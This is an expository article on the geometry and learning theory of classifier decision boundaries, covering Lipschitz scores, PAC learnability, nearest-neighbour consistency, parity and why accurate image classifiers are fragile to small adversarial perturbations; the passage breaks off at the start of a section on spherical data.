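# Smooth Boundaries, Learnable Boundaries and Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning

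## What is a decision boundary, and what does it mean for one to be smooth?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or one of the ten digits for a scanned numeral. The inputs that receive the same label form a region, and the surface where one region meets another is the classifier's decision boundary. A learning algorithm positions this surface using a finite set of labelled examples, and the classifier must then label inputs outside that set. Researchers often ask whether the boundary has to be smooth for a machine to learn it, and why a classifier can label nearly all ordinary inputs correctly when its boundary is so close to them that a tiny, well-chosen change moves them across it. Both questions depend on what "smooth" means, and researchers use the word in at least three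 senses.

### Scores, boundaries and accuracy

An input is a list of numbers. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space where each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Classifiers usually compute a continuous score function f from the input first, and when there are two labels, the sign of f determines which one the input gets. The decision boundary is then the set {f = 0}, ignoring the unusual case where f reaches zero without changing sign. With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the largest score, so the boundary consists of the points where two labels tie for the largest score.

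Most points in a 784-dimensional space look like television static, and a digit classifier will never receive them as inputs in ordinary use. The natural distribution is the probability distribution from which ordinary training and test inputs come, together with their true labels. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs from that distribution that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers estimate it on a test set, a sample they hold back from training. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each natural input falls, not on its distance from the boundary.

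### Inputs constructed to cross the boundary

An adversarial example is an input constructed, usually by making a small change to a natural one, so that the classifier errs even though the true label hasn't changed. Two measures of the size of a change are common. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed under the chosen measure.

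The usual budget for small colour images is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. Digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each value may move by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, alongside an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the larger photographs of ImageNet it uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different changes. Moving all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.7, over three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget would let an attacker move one value by half its range. Researchers chose such thresholds expecting that no change within them would alter what an image shows.

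Robust accuracy is the share of natural inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack can miss changes that would cause an error, so this count gives only an upper bound. Even the upper bound can be very low. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues list an ordinarily trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

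Attackers usually find these inputs by following the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights in small steps, using the gradient to choose the direction. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The version that needs the least computation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step, shifting every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) concludes from the success of such crude searches that even in networks that fail badly under attack, the scores near the data must be fairly simple and, at a coarse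 enough scale, smooth. If the scores were wildly irregular around natural images, the gradient would be a poor guide and the search would often get stuck, which seldom happens.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

The first sense concerns the score function. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where the double bars stand for distance. A small L means that the score changes slowly from place to place. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier itself can never have this property unless it gives every input the same label, because its answer jumps at the boundary. When people speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" they mean one whose score function is Lipschitz.

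A Lipschitz constant L for the score f gives a lower bound on the distance from an input x to the boundary. Let z be the boundary point nearest to x. The score at z is zero, so |f(x)| = |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L ‖x − z‖, and x must lie at least |f(x)|/L away from the boundary. If L is known, computing the score once therefore gives a radius within which no change to x alters the label. This guarantees only that the label is stable, so a label that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout that radius.

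"Smooth" can also describe the boundary surface itself. The relevant quantity is then curvature, or how sharply the surface bends at a point. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere, and a straight line or a plane has curvature zero.

In the third, looser sense, a boundary is smooth if it keeps a wide margin from the data. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. Textbook drawings probably encourage this usage, since the bad boundary in them tends to be both wriggly and very close to the training points. An attacker cannot make a classifier mislabel a correctly classified input with a change smaller than the input's margin, so robust accuracy at budget ε is in effect the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a margin above ε. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in a footnote that how easy it is to fool a classifier at a given input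 therefore depends on the distance to the boundary and not on the boundary's shape.

### How the meanings come apart

For any region, let f(x) be the distance from x to the region's edge, positive inside the region and negative outside. This is the signed distance function, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, however jagged the edge. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof, which goes roughly as follows. Suppose x and y lie on the same side, and let z be the edge point nearest to y. The path from x through y to z reaches the edge, so the distance from x to the edge is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y to the edge. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the edge at some point w. The distance from x to the edge is at most ‖x − w‖, and the distance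 from y is at most ‖w − y‖. These two lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the sum of the two distances, which is the difference between f(x) and f(y), is at most ‖x − y‖.

So a slowly varying score can have a boundary of any shape. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) also showed this in practice in *Pay attention to your loss*. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a curve built by repeatedly adding smaller triangular teeth to its edges. The network fitted the near-fractal outline closely. They also trained such a network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, after replacing the true labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels.

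Their scaling argument starts from the fact that any ordinary feed-forward network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 but leaves every input's label unchanged, so the boundary, accuracy and robustness stay the same. A Lipschitz constant alone therefore gives no information about robustness. It becomes informative when compared with the size of the scores at the data, as in the bound |f(x)|/L, because the scaling cancels out.

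Two boundaries can be equally smooth in both other senses and still have very different margins. Suppose the data are a positive example at (1, 0.01) and a negative example at (−1, −0.01). The vertical line x₁ = 0 and the horizontal line x₂ = 0 both classify the two points correctly, so they have the same clean accuracy. Both lines have zero curvature, and each is the zero set of a score with Lipschitz constant 1, namely the coordinate x₁ or x₂. But the vertical line is at distance 1 from each point and the horizontal line at distance 0.01, so an attacker must move a point a hundred times as far to cross the vertical line as to cross the horizontal one.

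Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that something similar happens in real classifiers. The data in the example vary widely along the first axis and hardly at all along the second. A boundary can tilt towards such a low-variance direction, without losing accuracy, until it lies close to the data and almost parallel to them. Images have many such directions. Separately, thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score.

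The opposite combination is just as easy to construct. Suppose that all positive examples lie on the line x₂ = 1 and all negative ones on x₂ = −1, and let the boundary be the wave

x₂ = 0.01 sin(1000 x₁).

The wave has a curvature of 0.01 × 1000² = 10,000 at its crests, so it bends as tightly there as a circle of radius 0.0001. But it stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so every example has a margin of about 0.99. A classifier with this boundary is almost as robust as one with the straight line x₂ = 0, whose margin is 1.

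The wave also shows how loose the Lipschitz guarantee can be. The obvious score for it is f(x) = x₂ − 0.01 sin(1000 x₁), whose steepest slope L is √(10² + 1²), or about 10. At the data |f| is close to 1, so the bound |f(x)|/L guarantees a margin of about 0.1, roughly a tenth of the true one. The signed distance to the same wave has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives the true margin exactly. The two results differ only because of the choice of score, since the boundary and the data are the same.

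Curvature and fragility may still go together in practice. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that in trained networks, attacks tend to succeed in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. This pattern results from training, and geometry alone does not require it. The question about learning needs the same care, because a theorem that assumes a slowly varying score still allows a boundary shaped like a snowflake.

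### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks on classifiers predate the deep networks that made them famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. The question of why accurate classifiers have such thin margins took its present form in 2013, when two groups made what Brau and colleagues credit as independent discoveries.

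Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), a group from computer security, extended the attacks to non-linear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. These classifiers included neural networks and support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin. The group treated evasion as an optimisation problem, using gradient descent on the score to make a malicious sample look as legitimate as possible without moving it further than a set distance. They kept going past the boundary because a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly. On malware hidden in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove it, they found that the detectors were easy to evade.

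The other group worked on image recognition and gave the phenomenon its name. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from the assumption, common to many learning methods, that images close enough to a training image will receive the same label. They then searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a label of their choosing. One of their MNIST networks misclassified 1.54% of test images and no training images. Constructed changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. In the same network, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. For AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about ten times smaller, and was enough to make the network label a series of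 unrelated photographs "ostrich".

To test whether adversarial examples exploit accidental weak spots specific to each network, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They constructed adversarial examples against the first network, enlarged the changes to size 0.1, and gave the resulting images to the second. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images altered by random noise of equal size, which suggests that a good part of what caused the errors was common to both networks.

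To explain adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. They warned that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, and by the scaling argument above, the figure means little without the size of the scores. They could only guess how a network that generalises so well to new images could fail on images that a person cannot distinguish from them.

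## Does a boundary have to be smooth to be learnable?

A classifier generalises if its low training error carries over to new inputs from the natural distribution. Learning theory gives exact conditions for when this is possible, and the most general ones don't involve the shape of the boundary. Smoothness is an additional assumption that reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Here it usually means smoothness of the boundary surface itself, which theorists measure by the number of derivatives the surface has. Learning in this section means reaching a low error on natural inputs, not robust accuracy, which can require many more examples.

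### Learnable classes

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of learnability in 1984, later called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. It assumes a class of candidate boundaries that includes the true one. The class is learnable if, for any target error τ and failure probability δ above zero, some algorithm given n labelled examples returns a classifier with error at most τ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number n may depend on τ and δ, but the same n must suffice for every boundary in the class and every distribution of inputs. Valiant also required the algorithm to finish in a reasonable time. Many later results omit this requirement and concern only the number of examples needed.

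Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive above some unknown threshold. A learner that places its own threshold at the smallest positive example errs only on inputs between the true threshold and that example. Its error exceeds τ only if all n examples miss the interval just above the true threshold that holds a share τ of the natural distribution. This happens with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−τn). So 300 examples are enough to keep the error at or below 1% with at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution.

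The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single point either label, but it can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they can't produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Ignoring computing time, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by τ.

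Neither definition mentions smoothness, and it is easy to construct a learnable class in which every boundary is jagged. One such class consists of 1,000 copies of the Koch snowflake in different positions, one of which is the true region. A copy with an error above τ agrees with n random examples with probability at most exp(−τn), so the probability that any such copy agrees with all n is at most 1,000 × exp(−τn). About 990 examples are therefore enough to bring the error below 1% with 95% confidence.

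Suppose the label is positive wherever sin(ωx) is positive, for an unknown frequency ω. The score function has infinitely many derivatives, and the boundary is a row of evenly spaced points. But for any n, a suitable ω can give any labels to the points 0.1, 0.01, ..., 10⁻ⁿ. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, so no fixed sample size is enough to guarantee learning for every frequency and every distribution.

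### Irregular boundaries and unlimited data

PAC learning requires a class of candidates in advance. Another kind of guarantee needs no such class and lets the sample grow indefinitely. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), nobody knew until 1977 whether any learning rule could approach the lowest possible error for every distribution. That year, Charles Stone proved that nearest-neighbour rules do. Such a rule labels a new input by a majority vote among the k training examples closest to it.

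The error of a k-nearest-neighbour rule depends on k. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider inputs spread evenly over an interval, each with a 90% chance of a positive label regardless of its position. The best classifier always predicts "positive" and is wrong 10% of the time. A rule that copies the label of the single nearest example is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels, the example's or the new input's, is negative. Its error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, and more data does not reduce it. Stone's theorem requires k to grow without limit as the number of examples n grows, so that the noise averages out, and k/n to shrink to zero, so that the neighbours come from an ever smaller region.

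No boundary is too irregular for the k-NN rule to learn. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) gives a proof that starts from Luzin's theorem. However irregular the probability of a positive label is as a function of the input, it is continuous on some closed set that holds all but an arbitrarily small share of the distribution. Another proof uses Lebesgue's density theorem. Around almost every point of a region, the fraction of a small ball that lies inside the region approaches one as the ball shrinks, so the neighbours there eventually vote correctly. If the inputs are spread evenly over the plane, the exceptions for a snowflake lie on the curve itself, which has zero area.

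Stone's theorem depends partly on the geometry of finite-dimensional space. *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?* (2011) points out that the theorem fails in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

### The price of assuming nothing

Stone's theorem doesn't specify how many examples a learning rule needs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a version of the no-free-lunch theorem which shows that no fixed number is enough for every distribution. For any learning rule, any sample size and any error rate below 50%, there is a distribution on which a perfect classifier exists but the rule's expected error is at least that rate.

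Suppose a million inputs are equally likely and a coin toss fixes the label of each. A learner with 1,000 examples has the labels of at most 1,000 inputs. The other labels are independent of its training data, so its error averaged over the coin tosses is about 49.95%. Every such learner must therefore do that badly on at least one labelling, which can differ between learners. With ten million examples, the training data include almost every input, and memorisation reduces the expected error to about 0.002%. This is consistent with Stone's result, which fixes the distribution and then lets the sample grow, whereas in the no-free-lunch theorem the bad distribution depends on the sample size.

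Luc Devroye's slow-rate theorem removes even that dependence. For any rule, and any sequence of error levels that starts no higher than 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution on which the rule's expected error stays at or above the sequence at every sample size. This distribution again has a perfect classifier. A nearest-neighbour rule still converges on it, but can take arbitrarily long, so a useful guarantee needs some assumption about the problem.

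### What smoothness buys

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a widely used smoothness assumption in 1999. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, describe the setting. One of the d input coordinates serves as height, and the boundary is the surface

x_d = g(x₁, …, x_{d−1}),

with one label below it and the other above. The number α says how smooth g is. Roughly, g has α derivatives, all within a fixed bound. With α = 1 the surface has a limited slope, and with α = 2 it also has limited curvature.

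Even a bound on the surface's derivatives doesn't make the class PAC learnable. For any number of inputs in a row at height 1/2, a surface with small enough ripples can pass just above any subset of them and just below the rest without breaking the bound, so the VC dimension is infinite. A guarantee of learnability therefore requires restricting the distribution as well. Hu and colleagues assume that the inputs have a bounded density, which prevents them from all lying in the thin layer where the ripples are.

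The best achievable error then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−α/(α + d − 1)),

provided that no input has a near-even chance of either label. A rough argument explains the exponent. Divide the d − 1 coordinates other than height into cells of width h. Within a cell, a polynomial can follow the surface to within about h^α. The column above each cell contains about n × h^(d−1) examples, which locate the surface to within about 1/(n × h^(d−1)). Narrow cells make the polynomial more accurate but leave fewer examples in each column. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(α + d − 1)), and h^α is then the rate above.

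Solving for n gives the sample size needed for a given error. The table shows this size for an error of 10%, ignoring constants, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Dimension d | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 320,000 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 560,000 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 3 × 10³⁹² | 6 × 10¹⁹⁶ |

Smoothness makes a boundary much easier to learn in ten dimensions. In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the 60,000 training images would be enough only if the boundary had more than 200 bounded derivatives. The amount of data needed grows with the number of dimensions, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

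Deep networks can match the rate in principle. Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, allow for ambiguous inputs through a noise exponent q, which is large when few inputs have a near-even chance of either label. They proved that suitable networks exceed the lowest possible error by at most about

n^(−α(q + 1)/(α(q + 2) + (d − 1)(q + 1))),

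up to logarithmic factors. Tsybakov's lower bound for all methods has q in place of the last (q + 1), and both exponents tend to α/(α + d − 1) as q grows. For smaller q, Hu and colleagues closed the gap with a different network classifier, as did Meyer (2022), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting*. Both results need an extra condition, which in effect makes q an exact description of the noise near the boundary and not merely a limit on it.

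Real image problems are far easier than these worst cases. Kim and colleagues also trained networks to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 in MNIST. Going from 50 to 5,000 training images per class cut the test error from 6.8% to 0.7%. With d = 784 and α = 2, the formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the error by only about 1% of its current value. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the error fell from 34% to 12%, which is a slower improvement but still much faster than the worst case. Smoothness of the boundary can't be the whole reason that networks learn these tasks.

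### Few relevant dimensions, or an empty gap

A boundary in a space of many dimensions can still have a simple structure. Suppose that its height depends on only two of the other 783 coordinates. There are about 306,000 possible pairs, and picking the right one takes roughly 130 extra examples at an error of 10%, by the counting argument used for the snowflakes. The remaining problem is three-dimensional, so the formula with α = 2 gives 100 examples instead of 3 × 10³⁹². Constants would raise both figures, but the total no longer grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

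Hu and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for deep networks, in which the rate depends on an "effective dimension" that may be much smaller than d. Meyer also obtains nearly optimal rates that avoid the curse of dimensionality when the problem satisfies additional constraints. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats functions composed of a chain of steps, each a smooth function of only a few variables, and proves matching lower bounds. The layers of a network suit such chains well. The theorems assume this structure, and whether natural images have it is an empirical question.

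The distribution can also make a problem easier by placing few inputs near the true boundary. Kim and colleagues assume that the probability of an input within distance s of the true boundary is at most a constant times s^γ. A large γ means that very few inputs lie close to the boundary. Under this assumption, d − 1 becomes (d − 1)/γ in their error bound, so a γ of 9 in ten dimensions has the same effect on the exponent as reducing the problem to two dimensions. In the limit of large γ, the exponent depends on neither the dimension nor the smoothness of the boundary.

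The constants can still depend on both the smoothness α and the dimension d. With a gap of width r, a surface of smoothness α can have roughly r^(−(d−1)/α) separate bumps, each able to determine the label of a different cluster of inputs. A learner must see most of those clusters to do well, and their number grows exponentially with d. Low-dimensional structure is therefore probably the better explanation of why learning succeeds on images.

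To check that images have such a gap, Kim and colleagues blended pairs of cat and dog photographs and observed that the intermediate pictures look unrealistic. They show only five pairs, and a straight blend of two photographs need not pass near the closest point of the boundary. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) notes that many boundaries are valid when the region between the classes contains no data. If images do have this gap, a learner could choose any of these boundaries, including one right beside the data, and get the same clean accuracy.

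### Parity and the choice of algorithm

The rates above are in terms of the number of examples and leave out computation. Meyer acknowledges that finding the network in his theorem is typically infeasible in practice. For some boundaries, computation is the main obstacle to learning, and parity is the standard example.

The inputs are strings of d bits. The label is odd or even, depending on the number of ones in some fixed but unknown set S of positions, so flipping any single bit in S flips the label. If S contains every position, each string has the opposite label to all d of its nearest neighbours, so a vote among them always predicts the wrong label.

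Parity is irregular in how often its label changes, which makes it hard to learn, but its boundary can still be smooth. The label depends only on the number of ones in S, so parallel planes, one between each count and the next, separate the odd strings from the even ones. These planes have zero curvature, and with 100 bits in S, every string is at least 0.05 from the nearest plane.

Despite this, parity is easy to learn from noiseless examples, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the positions that belong to S and 0 for the others, and suppose that an odd count has label 1. If the string 110 has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ = 1. If 011 has label 1, then s₂ + s₃ = 1, and if 111 has label 0, then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. The first and last equations give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so S consists of the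 first and third positions.

With d + 10 random examples, the equations have a unique solution more than 99.9% of the time. So for 100 bits, 110 examples are enough to pick the right parity out of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. The VC dimension of the class is only d. The method depends on clean labels, since even a few wrong ones make the elimination fail. Nobody knows a fast general method for learning parity from noisy labels.

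Gradient training, however, can fail to learn parities. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network can represent any parity exactly with |S| + 1 hidden units, so the failure is not due to a limit on what networks can approximate, the subject of Cybenko's theorem. Shoshani and Shamir proved that when training starts from random Gaussian weights and a little random noise is added at each step, the number of steps needed for any meaningful progress grows exponentially with |S|.

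This happens because the gradient carries almost no information. Each hidden unit is active on one side of a plane, and its gradient depends on the difference between the numbers of odd and even strings there. For almost any plane, the two numbers are nearly equal. Shoshani and Shamir bound the average square of the resulting correlation by 6 × exp(−|S|/4), so for 100 bits the typical correlation is below 0.00001. The weights then drift almost at random. More data wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even when the algorithm uses the exact average gradient over all possible inputs.

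An older explanation, from Michael Kearns's work on algorithms that learn only from averages, is that every such algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir's result covers each particular parity, including the one over all d bits. Its constants are loose, and for networks of ordinary size it applies only to parities of roughly a thousand bits or more. They note that in practice, training fails on much smaller parities.

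A small change to the algorithm can reverse the result. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of setting the initial weights of the same two-layer network. With Gaussian weights, training on the parity of all d bits does no better than guessing unless it runs for exponentially many steps. With hidden weights chosen at random from +1 and −1, the network learns the parity perfectly in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with d. Gradient training can also learn parities of a few bits, and Abbe and colleagues cite a sample size of about d^(k−1) for a parity of k bits, up to logarithmic factors. For three bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 examples, while solving the linear equations takes about 110.

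More elaborate networks can also have trouble learning parity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reviews work in which transformers, the architecture behind large language models, could represent parity but struggled to learn it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers tree-shaped networks learning parity. Their loss has no spurious local minima of a certain kind, but learning can still stall halfway, at a point where a downhill path exists but is extremely flat.

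Whether a boundary is learnable thus depends on the class of boundaries it belongs to and on the algorithm that searches that class. Smoothness, a short list of candidates, however jagged they are, and a small number of relevant variables all narrow the class. The linear structure of parity also narrows the class, but only for an algorithm designed to use that structure.

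## How can a classifier be right almost everywhere and wrong close to almost every input?

Clean accuracy limits how many inputs a classifier gets wrong, but not how close those inputs are to the rest. A learner can therefore meet every guarantee described so far and still produce a boundary that passes very near almost every input. "Smooth" is used here in the third sense, a wide margin.

### Approximation with misplaced errors

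The difference between the number of errors and their location already matters in one of the founding theorems on neural networks. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here σ is a continuous function that goes from 0 to 1, and y·x is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. Suppose the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, is divided into regions numbered 1 to k, and let f(x) be the number of the region containing x. The regions can be as jagged as one likes, as long as they have a well-defined volume. By Cybenko's Theorem 3, for any tolerance τ above zero, some network G is within τ of f on all but at most a fraction τ of the cube's volume. If τ is below 1/2, rounding G to the nearest whole number gives the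 right label wherever G is within τ of f.

The label function f jumps at the boundary, so a network, whose output is continuous, can't match it everywhere. Luzin's theorem, also used in the proof for nearest-neighbour rules, gives a continuous function h that equals f except on a set of volume at most τ. Cybenko's main result is that a network with enough hidden units can stay within τ of any continuous function at every point of the cube. A network that stays within τ of h is therefore within τ of f except on that set.

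All the errors come from the first step, because h can take any values where it differs from f. Cybenko notes that the volume of the misclassified points can be made as small as desired, but the theorem "does not guarantee their location". For a single closed region (one that includes its own edge), he gives another construction that controls the location. Here h equals 1 inside the region and falls steadily to 0 at distance τ outside it. If a network's output stays within 1/2 of h and is thresholded at 1/2, the network can err only in the thin shell just outside the region.

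Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how close their errors are to a typical input. Suppose a classifier on the unit square errs only inside a million discs of radius 0.000001, arranged in a grid with a spacing of 0.001. The discs cover about 0.0003% of the square, so the classifier is right on 99.9997% of evenly spread inputs. But no input is more than about 0.0007 from an error, and the average distance is about 0.0004. If the errors instead filled a single disc of the same total area in the middle of the square, the clean accuracy would be the same, but the average distance would be about 0.38.

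Cybenko's theorem measures errors by volume, which isn't the same as clean accuracy. Natural images take up almost none of the cube, so a network whose errors fill a millionth of the volume could still mislabel every natural image. The proof also works with the natural distribution in place of volume, because Luzin's theorem holds for any probability distribution on the cube. That version of the theorem guarantees high clean accuracy, but it still doesn't control where the errors are.

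### Errors that become rarer and denser

Cybenko's theorem allows scattered errors but does not show that any learning method produces them. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved that some methods do when the training data contain label noise (wrong labels on some examples). These methods produce interpolating classifiers, which reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones.

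One of their classifiers takes a vote among the k nearest training examples, and an example's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it. At a training example, that example outweighs all the others, so the classifier interpolates. Elsewhere the vote averages out the noise, much like an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule.

Suppose that each neighbour's label is weighted by one divided by its distance from the new input, and that the input has ten correctly labelled neighbours at distance r and one mislabelled neighbour. The ten correct labels have a combined weight of 10/r, so the classifier gives the wrong label only if the input is within r/10 of the mislabelled example. In three dimensions, a pocket of error with that radius has a thousandth of the volume of a ball of radius r.

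As the sample grows, and k grows with it at a suitable rate, these pockets take up a vanishing share of the distribution, and the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible. But the pockets also get closer together. Belkin and colleagues prove this by covering the domain with a finite number of balls of small radius s. Given enough data, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled example, and an interpolating classifier must reproduce its label. Every input lies in one of the balls, so it is within 2s of an error. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the errors become dense in the limit.

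The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a closed, bounded region with a density above zero, and that every input has some chance of receiving a wrong label. Interpolation alone then makes the errors dense, and the averaging elsewhere makes them rare. Belkin and colleagues point out that, as data accumulate, a closely related rule misclassifies any given input infinitely often, even though the share of inputs it gets wrong tends to zero.

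### Label noise in finite samples

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, calculated how much data is enough to bring the errors close, which a limit theorem doesn't specify. They assumed that the data lie in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely balls of radius ε/2, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. By their formula, about 990,000 examples give at least a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled one. If every ball does, any interpolating classifier has an error within the budget ε of every input.

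*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumption that each ball contains a single class. Its theorem applies to any closed, bounded set of inputs. If covering the set takes N balls of radius ε/2, the required sample size grows slightly faster than N and is inversely proportional to the noise rate and to the set's probability. With that many samples, there is a high probability that every interpolating classifier fails at budget ε on inputs that make up at least a quarter of the set's probability.

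However, N is usually enormous. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, covering the cube that contains the MNIST images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ smaller cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The images probably occupy a set of far fewer dimensions, which would need fewer cubes, but the explanation still doesn't work. Paleka and Sanyal found that attacks made CIFAR-10 networks fail on 80% of inputs at a budget of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at 0.004 with 10% noise. The theorem could account for such a small difference only if the data had fewer than two dimensions.

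A better proof also cannot lower the sample size if it must hold for every distribution and every interpolating classifier. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region with hardly any other inputs nearby. Paleka and Sanyal prove that in high dimensions this works for as many as 1.01ᵈ training examples, which is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072.

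Label noise can therefore explain the fragility of networks trained on 50,000 images only if these networks spread each error well beyond the mislabelled image. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this could happen using data that lie along a line in the plane. Each error region is shaped like a T, very narrow where it crosses the line and wide just above it. The stem covers only one training example, but a small upward change moves many neighbouring inputs into the head of the T.

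In experiments, label noise harms robustness far more than clean accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to separate noisy copies of one handwritten 0 from noisy copies of one handwritten 1, after flipping some of the labels. When the copies were noisy enough, the networks fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Over a range of label-noise rates, the test error then stayed near zero while the error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points. The error under attack also rose much faster than the test error on the full MNIST set.

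Two further results suggest that label noise is only part of the cause. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing noisy labels isn't enough to make a network robust. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with human annotators' labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. The annotators tended to mislabel unusual images, which probably had few other images close to them.

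### The sphere

Errors can be close to almost every input even when all the training labels are correct. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this for data spread evenly over a sphere.

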